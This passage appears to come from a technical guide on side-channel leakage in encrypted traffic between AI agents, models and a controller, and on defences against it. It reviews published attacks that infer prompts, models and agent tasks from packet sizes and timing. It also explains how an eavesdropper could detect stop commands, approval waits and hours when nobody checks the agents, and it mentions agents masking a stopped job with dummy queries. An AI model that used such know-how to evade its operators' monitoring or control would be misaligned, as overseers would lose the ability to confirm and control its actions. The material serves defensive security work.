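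If the outage affected the whole fleet, all 500 agents may reconnect in the same second. Each should first wait a random time of up to 30 seconds, which reduces the load to about 17 handshakes a second.

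## Measuring what encrypted traffic still reveals

An observer who can't decrypt anything can still see 500 agents reconnect within half a minute, and can guess that they had just lost contact with their controller. TLS hides the contents of messages but leaves these features visible:

| Visible feature | Example on A17's link |
|---|---|
| Addresses | A17's machine keeps a connection open to the controller |
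| Size | "Stop job 42" is longer or shorter than other messages |
| Direction | The command goes to A17, while heartbeats go to the controller |
| Timing | Heartbeats leave every 30 seconds, and the command arrives between two of them |
| Bursts | A long policy update arrives as several packets in a row, all in the same direction |

Sizes remain visible because the usual encryption methods don't disguise a message's length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

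size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

where C is a constant. In TLS 1.3, C is normally 22 bytes per record: 5 for the header, 1 for the type of content and 16 for the check value. The signed command "stop job 42" takes 172 bytes, so it travels in a record of 194. "Restart job 42" is three letters longer and makes a record of 197. An observer who knows both lengths can tell the two orders apart without a key.

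Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that network traffic doesn't show which program opened a connection, and that unrelated services often share a content-delivery network, which relays traffic for many companies' servers. If all 500 agents connect through one gateway, an observer beyond it sees their traffic mixed together.

Shared hosting also lets a few companies see traffic to many of the servers that agents use. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) looked up the hosts of 1,424 public servers that offer tools to AI agents. Cloudflare handled traffic for 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together handled traffic for 75%. Each company can see the traffic to the servers it hosts, but not everything else the agents do.

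### Training a classifier and scoring it

If messages have a few fixed lengths, a list of those lengths may be all an observer needs. For more varied traffic, the observer can train a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples:

1. The observer runs the same software as the victim, or something similar, and records its encrypted traffic during known activities. Each recording is called a trace and gets a label, such as "policy update".
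2. A program reduces each trace to a set of numbers called features, such as the number of packets in each direction, the median gap between packets and the size of the largest burst.
3. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the labels. A random forest, for example, builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and lets them vote.
4. The observer tests the classifier on labelled traces that were not part of the training.
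5. The observer records the victim's traffic, computes the same features and takes the label that the classifier gives.

Step 4 needs new activities as well as new recordings. Otherwise the classifier may score well by recognising a prompt it has met before.

Researchers report the results in several ways. Recall is the share of a class's traces that the classifier labels correctly, and balanced accuracy is the average recall over all C classes:

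balanced accuracy = (recall₁ + recall₂ + … + recall_C) / C

Precision is the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct. It depends heavily on how rare the target is.

For example, the 500 agents renew their leases every 10 seconds, so the controller sends 4.32 million lease replies a day. It might also send 20 stop commands. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the stop commands and 99.9% of the lease replies. Its balanced accuracy is (95 + 99.9) / 2 = 97.45%, which sounds excellent. In a day it finds 19 of the 20 stop commands, but it also mislabels 4,320 lease replies as stop commands. Its precision is

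19 / (19 + 4,320) = 0.4%

so more than 99% of its alarms are false. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, it could mislabel only about one lease reply in two million. A useless classifier that labelled everything a lease reply would have an ordinary accuracy of 99.9995%, though its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

### Reading a model's answers from sizes and timing

Most research on AI traffic concerns the link to a remote language model. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that the sizes of these packets reveal the length of every token. "The job has stopped" and "The car has arrived" both give the lengths 3, 4, 4 and 8, counting the spaces, so lengths alone don't determine the text.

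Weiss and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by training a language model to turn lengths back into sentences. They gave it the previous sentence as context and sample answers from the same assistant so it could learn the style. It accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and revealed the topic of 53%. The attack worked on services from OpenAI and Microsoft, which did not pad their messages at the time.

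Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used only the gaps between packets. To save time, some services have a small model draft several tokens and a large model check them all at once. Predictable text passes the check and arrives quickly, while surprising text has to be corrected and arrives more slowly, so the gaps between packets depend on the content of the answer.

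Carlini and Nasr sent two prompts about 100 times each to models they ran themselves, and trained a classifier on the gaps between packets. The classifier almost always identified which of the two prompts a victim had sent. On open-source systems, they identified the topic of a conversation with more than 90% precision. On commercial services their results were more limited, but they could distinguish particular messages or infer the user's language.

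McDonald and Bar Or combined sizes and timing in Whisper Leak, an attack they tested on 28 commercially available models. The attacker wants to know whether a user is asking about one sensitive topic, here the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They inserted random extra spaces so that the services could not answer repeated questions from a cache. From the recorded traffic, they kept only the sizes of the TLS records and the time between them.

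They trained three kinds of classifier on this data and held back a fifth of the question versions for testing. Their main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision changes as the classifier finds more of the targets. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models in their results table, although they write 17 in the text. The lowest score was 71%.

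Conversations about money laundering are much rarer in real traffic than in this data, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. For 17 models, they project 100% precision when the classifier finds 5% to 20% of the targets. For eight of those models, the projected precision is still 100% when it finds half.

These projections are weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody recorded traffic in that ratio. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision drops from 100% when the classifier finds 20% of the targets to 10.5% when it finds 50%. A single false alarm could explain the drop. If the test included a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343, one false alarm would correspond to 4.27 per 10,000 conversations, and the projected precision would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%. A projected precision of 100%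 would then mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,300 unrelated questions, which is too few to show that its false alarm rate is below one in 10,000.

McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative reading of their results. They found that the attack on one model kept improving with more training data, so an observer with more resources might do better than they did. An observer who sees many conversations by the same person can also wait for several alarms before acting.

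### Identifying agents and their users

An agent's traffic varies more than a chatbot's because the agent also uses tools. When it generates an image, for example, it may send a short description, pause, and then send a large burst of data. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system built to exploit these differences.

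The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT for tasks such as writing, programming or searching research papers. For each one, they prepared 150 prompts that would make it use its special functions. An automated browser submitted the prompts while another program recorded the traffic, which gave 7,311 usable traces. AgentPrint divides each trace into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction. A neural network then learns the patterns in these counts.

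Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). AgentPrint identified the agent with an average F1 of 0.866 when the observer saw all the browser's traffic, and 0.824 when they saw only the traffic to OpenAI. Guessing among the 50 agents would be right about 2% of the time.

The scores fell only slightly, to 0.848 and 0.812, when the researchers added 428 traces from 166 agents that AgentPrint had not been trained on. OpenAI's store contained 755,297 GPTs in October 2024, so an observer of real users would encounter far more unfamiliar agents and probably raise far more false alarms.

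The researchers also tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used. The users were simulated, with a language model inventing their working days and choosing their agents. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, AgentPrint's top three guesses included the correct occupational group 73.9% of the time. This fell to 58.9% when the researchers included all 923 occupations in their database.

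For 49 real people, the corresponding figure was 69.1%. Zhang and colleagues asked them to rank the agents they would use at work, then added random errors to imitate mistakes in identifying the agents. They did not record these people's traffic. The sample was also uneven: 33 of the 49 worked as managers, as technologists, or as clerks and service staff, so naming those three groups for everyone would have been right 67% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that traffic can identify an agent, but weak evidence that it can reveal a real user's occupation.

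### Identifying models and the tasks of agent teams

The broadest measurements come from *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests whether an observer who sees only the time, size and direction of each packet, and no addresses, can identify the model that answers a prompt, the kind of prompt, and the task of a whole team of agents.

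For the first two questions, they sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. The prompts covered six categories, including code generation, mathematics and summarising. For the third question, teams of two to five agents worked on tasks in 10 categories, such as bargaining, fixing bugs and analysing contracts. Some runs used a star pattern, in which a central planner assigned all the work. Others used what the paper calls a graph, in which the agents communicated directly with one another.

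The headline results are higher than the detailed ones:

| What the observer infers | Score from guessing | Headline result | Detailed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models answered | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of 6 kinds of prompt the user sent | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4%, from the answers alone |
| Which of 10 kinds of task the team performed | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% for graphs, 86.0% for stars |

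Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain the differences. They also report 2,838 team runs in the abstract but 3,970 usable ones when describing their method. The lower scores are safer to cite and still far above chance.

A classifier identified the model 94.2% of the time from burst features alone, compared with 66.5% from timing features and 30.2% from total volume and direction. It could still easily distinguish two models built on the same base model, so it apparently recognises the whole serving system, including the model's style of answering, and not just the architecture. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 92.2% when the number of candidate models rose from 5 to 20.

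For the teams, the most informative features included the sizes of the messages that agents sent to their models. Without any size features, an observer could still identify the task from the order and timing of the work, with a balanced accuracy of 54.0% for graphs and 58.7% for stars. An observer could also identify it from only part of the team's traffic, with an accuracy of 66.5% for graphs and 78.0% for stars from a single agent, and 84.3% and 85.9% from up to four agents.

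The classifier identified the task 83% of the time when it was trained and tested on the same coordination pattern, but only 52% of the time when it was trained on one pattern and tested on the other. An observer who doesn't know how a team is organised is therefore much less accurate, but can still identify the task five times as often as by guessing.

Pouryousef and colleagues made the observer's work easier. They gave the observer labelled examples of every possible answer, so the classifier was never tested on an unfamiliar model or task. The observer also knew where each interaction began and ended. On a real network, A17 may work on several jobs at once, and the observer would have to separate their packets before classifying them.

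The agent teams all used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own server. The researchers recorded the traffic on the server's internal interface, so it had none of the delays and losses of an outside network. Using a single model isolates the effect of the task, but doesn't show how well the attack would work on a fleet that mixes several large commercial models. The observer saw only messages between agents and the model, so the study didn't measure messages between agents, or between agents and a controller.

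### Evidence about controllers

Published measurements of the traffic between AI agents and a separate controller are hard to find and may not exist. Two other kinds of traffic resemble it in different ways.

Dangol recorded AI agents exchanging tasks and results through the Agent2Agent protocol under one orchestrator, a program that delegates the work. This traffic resembles a control plane more than a conversation with a model does. The agents performed nine kinds of workflow, each in three versions with different combinations of agents. A classifier used addresses, sizes, directions and timing to identify the kind of workflow 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. It was right 37% of the time after three-tenths of the workflow and 67% after four-tenths.

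Early recognition matters because an observer can act on it. In a separate test, Dangol's simulated attacker recognised a workflow from its opening, started a competing action, and finished first in nearly every contested round. But the classifier lost its advantage on combinations of agents it hadn't been trained on. Dangol also found that traffic between ordinary cloud services was at least as easy to classify, so the leak isn't specific to AI.

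*Heimdallr* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025; first appeared at a 2022 conference) studied actual controllers, though these managed network switches, not AI agents. The controllers ran at four sites an average of 170 kilometres apart and exchanged heartbeats, state updates and election messages over encrypted links. The researchers recorded 3.3 million control packets and mixed them with internet traffic, video, email and messages from other distributed systems.

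A classifier separated control traffic from other traffic with an F1 score of 96% when the observer saw several sites, and 92% to 93% when they saw one. It could also identify the protocols. With several sites in view, it scored 81% for Raft (the election protocol with numbered terms), 82% for a protocol that checks which machines are running, and 91% for the protocol that controls the switches.

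Finding the leading controller was simpler. The leader sent at least twice as much data as the others, so Seo and colleagues counted each machine's packets and looked for one far above the average. When they disconnected the leader, the traffic showed the other machines competing for the role and one of them taking over. An attacker who wants to disable a control plane could use this to choose a target.

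These findings apply to an agent's link with its controller to different degrees:

| Finding | Where researchers measured it | Relevance to agents and controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, directions and timing remain visible | TLS traffic in general | Applies directly |
| An observer can find the leading controller and notice a replacement | Controllers of network switches | Probably applies to controllers with similar protocols |
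| An observer can identify the kind of task | Messages between agents, and between agents and a model | Plausible, but the accuracy is unknown |
| An observer can recover text or identify the model | Streamed answers from models | Applies only if an agent streams its model's output to the controller |

None of these studies tested whether an observer can recognise a stop order, a lost agent or a refused approval, so the claims below about those events are inferences.

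### What an observer could infer about the example fleet

Control messages are in some ways easier to recognise than a model's answers, because there are only a few kinds and each has a nearly constant length. An observer with a registered agent on the same control plane can decrypt that agent's messages, match them with the encrypted records, and use the matches to label everyone else's traffic.

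Suppose the controller sends a message to all 500 agents within two seconds. If this happens every minute and the length never changes, the messages are probably epoch markers. A broadcast outside the schedule might be a policy update, a new key or an order for every agent to stop. Length helps an eavesdropper tell these apart. A short order fits in about 200 bytes, while an announcement of a new ML-DSA-44 key needs 1,312 bytes for the public key alone. A long broadcast could therefore reveal that the organisation is changing its signature algorithm.

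The observer still has to account for how rare emergency stops are. If the operator sends three policy updates a week and two emergency stops a year, and the observer can't tell them apart by length, an unscheduled broadcast has only a 2 in 158 (1.3%) chance of being an emergency stop. The agents' later traffic provides better evidence. Suppose their traffic to databases and models drops after 90% of emergency stops but only 1% of policy updates. In a year, the observer would expect 1.8 drops after stops and 1.56 after updates, so a broadcast followed by a drop has a 54% chance of being an emergency stop.

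Broadcasts to part of the fleet also reveal how agents are grouped. If the same 40 agents repeatedly receive messages together, they probably share a job, a policy or a department.

A missing heartbeat is harder to interpret. TLS usually runs over a protocol that resends lost packets, so a long gap suggests that A17 has crashed, someone has suspended its machine or the link has failed. An observer next to A17 can see whether it is still trying to send, but one next to the controller can't tell a crash from a failed link. A closed connection followed immediately by a new handshake is probably the routine reconnection when A17's certificate expires. If all 500 agents begin sending heartbeats to another address, the organisation has probably switched to its spare controller.

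An observer may learn more from how the controller responds to the silence than from the silence itself. With 30-second leases, the controller waits about 31 seconds after its last lease reply to A17 before giving job 42 to A18. An observer who repeatedly sees A18 receive a message and start work after the same delay can infer the lease length and which agent is the substitute. An attacker who can also block messages then knows how long a break A17 can work through before it stops.

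An approval request can reveal how an organisation makes decisions. Suppose A17 sends the controller a message longer than a heartbeat, then stops contacting the database and the model for eleven minutes. Software would normally answer much faster, so A17 is probably waiting for a person. If the controller then replies and A17 connects to a payment service two seconds later, the person probably approved a payment, but if A17 returns to other work, the person probably refused. The reply's length may show the answer directly, since "approved" is two letters longer than "denied".

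Someone who isn't on the network path may be able to time approvals too. *Fingerprinting Software-defined Networks* (2015) describes how a remote attacker can send test packets and tell from the delay whether a switch had to consult its controller. A customer who can send requests to A17 could try the same method to learn which requests need approval. An AI model's response time often varies by seconds, which would hide a quick automatic check but not a wait of several minutes for a person to approve the request.

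If no reply comes, the observer can't tell a silent refusal from a lost message or an absent approver. Several weeks of recordings may show when approvers are away. If requests sent between noon and one o'clock always wait until one for a reply, an attacker who has stolen A18's key knows that nobody is checking what the agents do during that hour.

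## Hiding message sizes and timing, and what it costs

An observer who times A17's approval requests relies on a few visible signals, and a countermeasure that hides one of them usually leaves the others. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) classifies defences by the signal they change: padding alters only the sizes of messages and delay alters only their timing, while dummy messages affect several signals at once. The main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are:

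| Countermeasure | What it hides | What it leaves visible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to a fixed size | The length of each message | Number, direction and timing | Bandwidth |
| Whole or batched replies | Lengths and gaps within a reply | Total length and total time | Waiting |
| Random delay | Exact timing | Size, direction and number | Waiting |
| Dummy messages | Which messages are real | Effects on A17's other connections | Bandwidth |
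| Equal messages at a constant rate | Size, timing and number on that link | That the link exists, and when it starts and ends | Bandwidth, and a wait of up to one interval |
| Relays | Who is communicating with whom | The traffic pattern at each end | Delay, and reliance on the relays |

### Padding

TLS 1.3 lets the sender pad a record by adding zeros after the byte that gives its content type. The zeros are encrypted with everything else, so an observer sees only the total length. The receiver strips them after decryption. TLS software doesn't normally pad unless an application asks it to. Mallawa's *net/tls_sw* proposes a Linux kernel option that adds a random number of zeros, up to a limit set by the application. The option is off by default.

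Random padding hides less than padding to a fixed size. "Stop job 42" makes a record of 194 bytes and "restart job 42" one of 197. If the controller adds between 0 and 48 bytes at random, an observer can identify about 6% of stop commands, because records of 194, 195 or 196 bytes can only be stop commands. Repeated messages reveal more. A17 sends 2,880 heartbeats a day, and the shortest of them almost certainly shows the true length. If every message is padded to 1,024 bytes, the observer learns nothing from length, however many messages they record.

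*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) measured both kinds of padding against an attack that uses packet sizes to identify which of 50 prompts a user sent. Padding each packet's text to 1,024 bytes cut the attack's accuracy to 2%, which is no better than guessing, but multiplied the amount of text sent by 230. Random padding of up to 48 bytes multiplied it by only five to eight. This brought accuracy close to 2% on two of the three systems tested, but on the third it fell only from 100% to about 30%. The factor of 230 is so high because a packet of model output may hold only a few letters, whereas padding a 194-byte control record to 1,024 bytes multiplies its size by about five.

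Several AI companies use random padding. Cloudflare added it after Weiss and colleagues showed how to reconstruct answers from token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers about their Whisper Leak attack in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft released fixes between August and October. Other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral has a similar field called "p", according to Microsoft.

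With Microsoft's fix, the attack's score on one model fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. Microsoft considers the remaining attack no longer a practical risk. Other results in the paper give this view some support, even though the drop is small. In an earlier round of tests, the attack scored 93.4% on the same model with no defence, and McDonald and Bar Or projected that only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct if the attacker wanted to find a tenth of the rare conversations. They give no projection for the model with the fix. The undefended score also differed by four points between the two rounds, nearly as much as the drop after the fix.

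Padding also has to stay in place along the whole route. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying language models and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies run themselves. Many other applications receive padded or batched text from a provider and then pass it to the user one token at a time, which exposes the lengths again. The same thing happens on a control plane if the controller pads its TLS records but the gateway doesn't. The controller can avoid this by putting the padding inside the signed message. The gateway then must not compress the message, because padding made of zeros compresses to almost nothing.

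Even perfect padding does not hide the order and timing of messages. In *NetEcho*, padding hid token lengths but not how many tokens arrived together. From that number alone, a classifier still identified a conversation's topic 54% to 78% of the time on systems that produce several tokens at once, compared with 10% by chance. On GPT-4o, the number of tokens revealed almost nothing.

Agent teams reveal more to an observer, because a team that fixes bugs alternates between model calls and other work in a different rhythm from one that analyses contracts. Pouryousef and colleagues identified a team's task 54.0% to 58.7% of the time from data without message sizes, against 10% by chance. Ideal padding would leave an observer with roughly the same data, so it would have cut the attack's accuracy by about 30 percentage points but left it more than five times as accurate as guessing.

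### Whole replies, batches and varied answers

A service that sends each reply all at once hides the length of each token and the gaps between tokens. An eavesdropper can still see the reply's total length and how long it took. People dislike waiting for a complete answer, but an agent usually can't act until it has the whole reply, so an operator can often turn streaming off with little downside.

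Batching is a compromise that gives only partial protection. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* combined the output of 20 rounds of generation into each packet, which cut the attack's accuracy from 65% to 9.2% on one system, from 49.2% to 11.2% on another and from 100% to 52% on the third. McDonald and Bar Or simulated batches of five tokens, which removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, however, the attack's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why. Some services that already sent large batches were also vulnerable. The attack scored 83.5% on one Gemini model that sent about 55 tokens at a time.

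On a control plane, batching suits routine reports but not stop commands, which shouldn't wait for a batch to fill. If A17 reports every five minutes instead of after each batch of deletions, the observer can no longer count the deletion batches from its reports.

Pouryousef and colleagues tried two measures that need no change to the network. The first added instructions before and after each prompt, without changing the task, and cut the classifier's accuracy at identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. The second changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Accuracy was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5, so protection did not increase steadily with randomness. In both tests the classifier had learned from traffic with the original settings, so an observer who retrained it on traffic with the altered prompts and temperatures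 would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. Neither measure affects control messages, because no model writes them.

### Delay

Delaying messages makes it harder to match each one to the event that caused it, but doesn't change its size. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* simulated the irregular delays of a heavily loaded server. The accuracy of an attack that used only timing fell from 14.4% to 6.4%, while that of an attack that used packet sizes stayed at 77.6%.

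An observer who sees the same kind of event often enough can also average out random delays. If the controller delays each reply by a random time of up to 10 seconds, the average of 100 delays is typically within about 0.3 seconds of 5 seconds, and the observer can subtract that average. Random delays also slow urgent messages. A17 deletes 600 records a minute, so a delay averaging 5 seconds lets it delete about 50 more after the operator orders it to stop.

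Holding every reply until a fixed minimum time has passed works better than adding a random delay when most replies are fast. Suppose the controller takes 5 milliseconds to answer a routine lease renewal, but 80 when it has to look up a policy. If it sends every reply 100 milliseconds after the request, an observer can't tell the two apart by their timing.

*Mirage* (2026) uses a similar method for model servers that store earlier work, where a fast reply can reveal that someone has recently sent the same prompt. It chooses a target time τ typical of replies that can't use stored work, and starts each reply after

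visible wait = max(actual wait, τ).

Replies that use stored work, and about 97% of those that don't, then start after the same wait. *Mirage* delays every token in a reply by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged. If the server held back only the first token, the tokens the model produced during the delay would arrive in a burst, and the size of the burst would show how long the server had held them.

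### Dummy messages

TLS 1.3 also allows records with no content, which the specification calls "potentially useful as a traffic analysis countermeasure" (quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, 2019). With padding, an empty record looks the same as a real one, and the receiver discards it after decryption.

Adding a few dummy packets does little to hide a conversation's topic. In a simulation, *NetEcho* inserted copies of real packets at random places in recorded conversations. With one dummy for every five real packets, the classifier still identified the topic correctly at least about 90% of the time in four of six tests. With equal numbers of dummy and real packets, its accuracy fell to between 12% and 39% in all six. McDonald and Bar Or injected enough packets to double or triple the traffic, but the attack's score on GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.1% to 93.3%. On some other models, the score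 based on packet sizes dropped by 17 or 18 points.

On the control plane, even perfect dummy messages can't hide the effect of a real command. Suppose the controller sends 20 real stop commands a day and 180 dummies of the same size, at similar times, and A17 and the other agents acknowledge them all. The dummies add less than 200 kilobytes of traffic, and to an observer each command has only a one in ten chance of being real. But suppose an agent's database traffic drops after 90% of real stops and 1% of dummies. On average, there would be 18 drops a day after real commands and 1.8 after dummies, so a command followed by a drop would be real 91% of the time.

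A17 could hide the drop in traffic by sending the database harmless queries for a while after its job ends. The operator would then find it harder to confirm from the traffic that the job had ended, and would need to check the database's log instead.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) tested decoy prompts on agents that browse the web. The decoys made it harder to infer what the user had asked from the sites the agent visited, but did not prevent it, because an agent can't research a subject without contacting sites about it.

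### Constant-rate sending

The strongest protection for a single link is to send messages of equal size at fixed intervals in both directions. At each interval, each side sends a real message if one is waiting and a dummy if not. The method also needs padding, because fixed timing alone would leave the message sizes visible.

For N agents, messages of S bytes and an interval of T seconds, the traffic in each direction is

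N × S × 86,400 / T bytes a day.

Sending one 1,024-byte message a second in each direction between the controller and each of 500 agents uses 44 GB a day each way, plus about 4% for network headers. At the controller, this is a steady 4.1 megabits per second each way, less than a high-definition video stream usually uses. The fleet's unpadded heartbeats and lease messages take roughly 1 GB a day each way, so hiding them multiplies the traffic by about 40. A stop command also has to wait for the next scheduled message, which takes half a second on average and up to a second.

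| Message size | Interval | Traffic per day, each way | Longest wait | Records A17 deletes while the command waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bytes | 10 s | 4.4 GB | 10 s | Up to 100 |
| 1,024 bytes | 1 s | 44 GB | 1 s | Up to 10 |
| 4,096 bytes | 10 s | 18 GB | 10 s | Up to 100 |
| 4,096 bytes | 1 s | 177 GB | 1 s | Up to 10 |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.1 s | 1.8 TB | 0.1 s | 1 |

Post-quantum signatures make the larger size necessary. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, too large for a 1,024-byte message. The controller could split the signed command across three messages, but the last would arrive two seconds after the first, so the command could take up to three seconds to arrive. The signed command fits into one 4,096-byte message, but using that size raises the total to 177 GB a day. A command with the larger ML-DSA-87 signature needs about 4,760 bytes once encrypted, so an organisation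 that has to use that version would need messages of perhaps 5,120 bytes, which would raise the total to 221 GB a day.

The 10-second rows match how often agents already renew their leases. If the controller pads all lease replies to the same length and puts "stop job 42" in the next one, the command crosses the network without adding a visible message. A17 must then keep requesting leases even when it has no job, or an eavesdropper will notice that the requests have ended and learn that it has stopped.

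Making all messages look alike also prevents an on-path attacker from blocking only the stop commands. The attacker has to cut the whole link to be sure of blocking a stop command, and A17's lease then expires.

The sending program must run on its own timer. If it waits for the controller to finish signing a real command, real messages will leave a few milliseconds late, and an observer could pick them out. Long messages need a queue, because a 100-kilobyte policy update takes 100 seconds at 1,024 bytes a second. A stop command should go to the front of that queue, and the observer can't see the reordering.

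*NetShaper* (2023) describes a less expensive method that lets the visible traffic follow the real traffic loosely. A tunnel sends data at regular intervals, but varies the amount according to how much is waiting, with random noise added. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any observation can tell an observer. In its simplest form, for any two real traffic patterns that the system protects from each other, and any visible pattern v,

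Pr(v | first pattern) ≤ e^ε × Pr(v | second pattern).

With ε = 0.1, any visible pattern is at most about 10.5% more likely under one real pattern than the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The ε values add up over repeated observations, so a day-long job gets less protection than a single command. *NetShaper* leaves systems with many machines to future work, so it doesn't cover a fleet of 500 agents.

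McDonald and Bar Or describe constant-rate sending as an option from earlier research, and Pouryousef and colleagues propose adaptive traffic shaping, combined with dummy packets and random delays, for future study. Neither group tested constant-rate sending. Messages of equal size sent on a fixed schedule reveal nothing through their size or timing, but nobody seems to have measured how well an implementation for agents keeps to that schedule.

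### Relays and the anonymity trilemma

Constant-rate sending leaves the addresses visible, so an observer can still count the agents and find the controller. Relays hide which addresses are communicating with each other. The simplest is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all traffic through one company's server. An observer near A17 sees only a connection to the VPN, but the company can see both ends. Tor sends traffic through several relays so that no single relay has both addresses, but an observer who watches both ends can match them by timing. A mix network makes this matching harder by delaying and reordering messages from many users.

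On the Ethereum blockchain, an attacker who can link a validator (a computer that confirms transactions) to an internet address knows which machine to attack. *Evaluating Tor-based Location Privacy for Ethereum Validators* (2026) examined a system in which validators send their own messages through Tor to break that link. A fleet's controller could hide its address in a similar way for the same reason, but a stop command would then depend on relays that the organisation doesn't run.

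Relays are subject to the anonymity trilemma, a limit that Das and colleagues published in 2018. A system can have at most two of strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth use. For example, each of the 500 agents might send one message every 30 seconds through relays that deliver it within a second. When a message reaches the controller, its sender must then be one of the 17 or so agents that sent something in the last second. All 500 agents become possible senders if the relays hold messages for 30 seconds, or if every agent sends a message each second, which takes 30 times the bandwidth. The fleet's constant-rate scheme takes the second approach.

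The result makes two strong assumptions: the observer can watch every link in the network, and strong anonymity leaves the observer only a negligible chance of doing better than a guess. *On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks* (2019) points out that the observer doesn't need to interfere, so the limit is no easier to meet against an attacker who also drops or delays messages. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compared the trilemma with three other published limits and found that the necessary overhead depends heavily on the observer's abilities and the kind of anonymity required. An organisation worried only about someone on the local Wi-Fi can therefore do well with much less overhead.

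One such partial measure is to split traffic between several relays, as TrafficSliver does for Tor, so that the operator of one entry relay sees only some of the packets. In a test on website traffic, *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) calculated how far three defences were from the best possible trade-off between hiding timing and distorting it. The two that add dummy packets were 0.028 and 0.034 bits away, and TrafficSliver was 0.124 bits away. Mix networks have more settings to balance, and *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator* (Piotrowska, 2021) presents a free program for comparing them before deploying a network.

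### Regular epochs reveal a fleet's rhythm

Epoch markers create a conflict between freshness and privacy. A marker sent to 500 agents every minute on the minute is easy to recognise even when encrypted. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an observer can use predictable markers to find when epochs begin, link messages from the same epoch, identify the machines that share an Epoch Bell and learn how often certain operations happen. They advise sending markers at irregular times, raising the counter by irregular amounts, and considering separate markers for separate groups.

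Irregular timing keeps a captured command valid for longer. With an epoch every 60 seconds and a lag of up to 25 seconds, A17 accepts two epochs, so a captured command stays valid for up to 120 seconds. If the Bell instead varies the gap at random between 30 and 90 seconds, two epochs are still enough, but they can last 180 seconds. If the gap varies between 20 and 100 seconds, a slow message may arrive two epochs late, so A17 has to accept three, and a captured command can stay valid for 300 seconds. The average number of markers is the same in all three cases. With irregular timing, A17 must also wait longer before it treats a missing marker as a sign of attack.

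If the counter increases irregularly, for example from 12 to 19 and then to 23, A17 can't tell from the numbers whether it has missed a marker, so each marker would also have to state the previous value. Irregular values are useful only where someone can read the markers, for example at the queue. On a link protected by TLS, an observer sees the timing but not the number.

Irregular timing also has limited effect, because a message that reaches all 500 agents within two seconds stands out whenever it comes. Constant-rate sending makes irregular timing unnecessary. The controller can forward the Bell's signed markers in its ordinary equal-sized messages, where the observer can't pick them out, so the Bell can send markers every 60 seconds and keep the shorter acceptance window.

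### Choosing a countermeasure

The choice depends mainly on the size of the largest message the link has to carry quickly and how long an urgent message can wait. The formula for constant-rate traffic uses these two values to calculate how much traffic the link must carry. If the organisation can afford that much traffic, constant-rate sending is the best choice.

An operator can often hide the size and timing of control messages, because they are small and few and an extra second of delay rarely matters. The operator of the example fleet could start by putting stop commands in lease replies padded to 4,096 bytes and sent every 10 seconds, then move to one message a second for agents whose mistakes are expensive. For 50 such agents, the faster schedule would use about 18 GB a day in each direction.

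Sending at a constant rate is less practical on the link between an agent and its model, because an agent may send the model 100 kilobytes of instructions and documents at a time. A constant-rate link that could carry this in one second would use 4.3 TB a day in each direction for 500 agents, nearly all of it dummy traffic. The organisation can instead turn streaming off and pad each reply to one of a few sizes, though a patient observer may still work out what kind of task the agent is doing. If that would be too damaging, the organisation can run the model on the same machine or private network as the agent, so that the observer never sees the traffic.

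## Testing an agent protocol against each attack

An organisation that builds its control plane on an existing agent protocol gets some defences ready-made and must add others. Two protocols are widely used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools such as databases and file systems. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents delegate tasks to one another.

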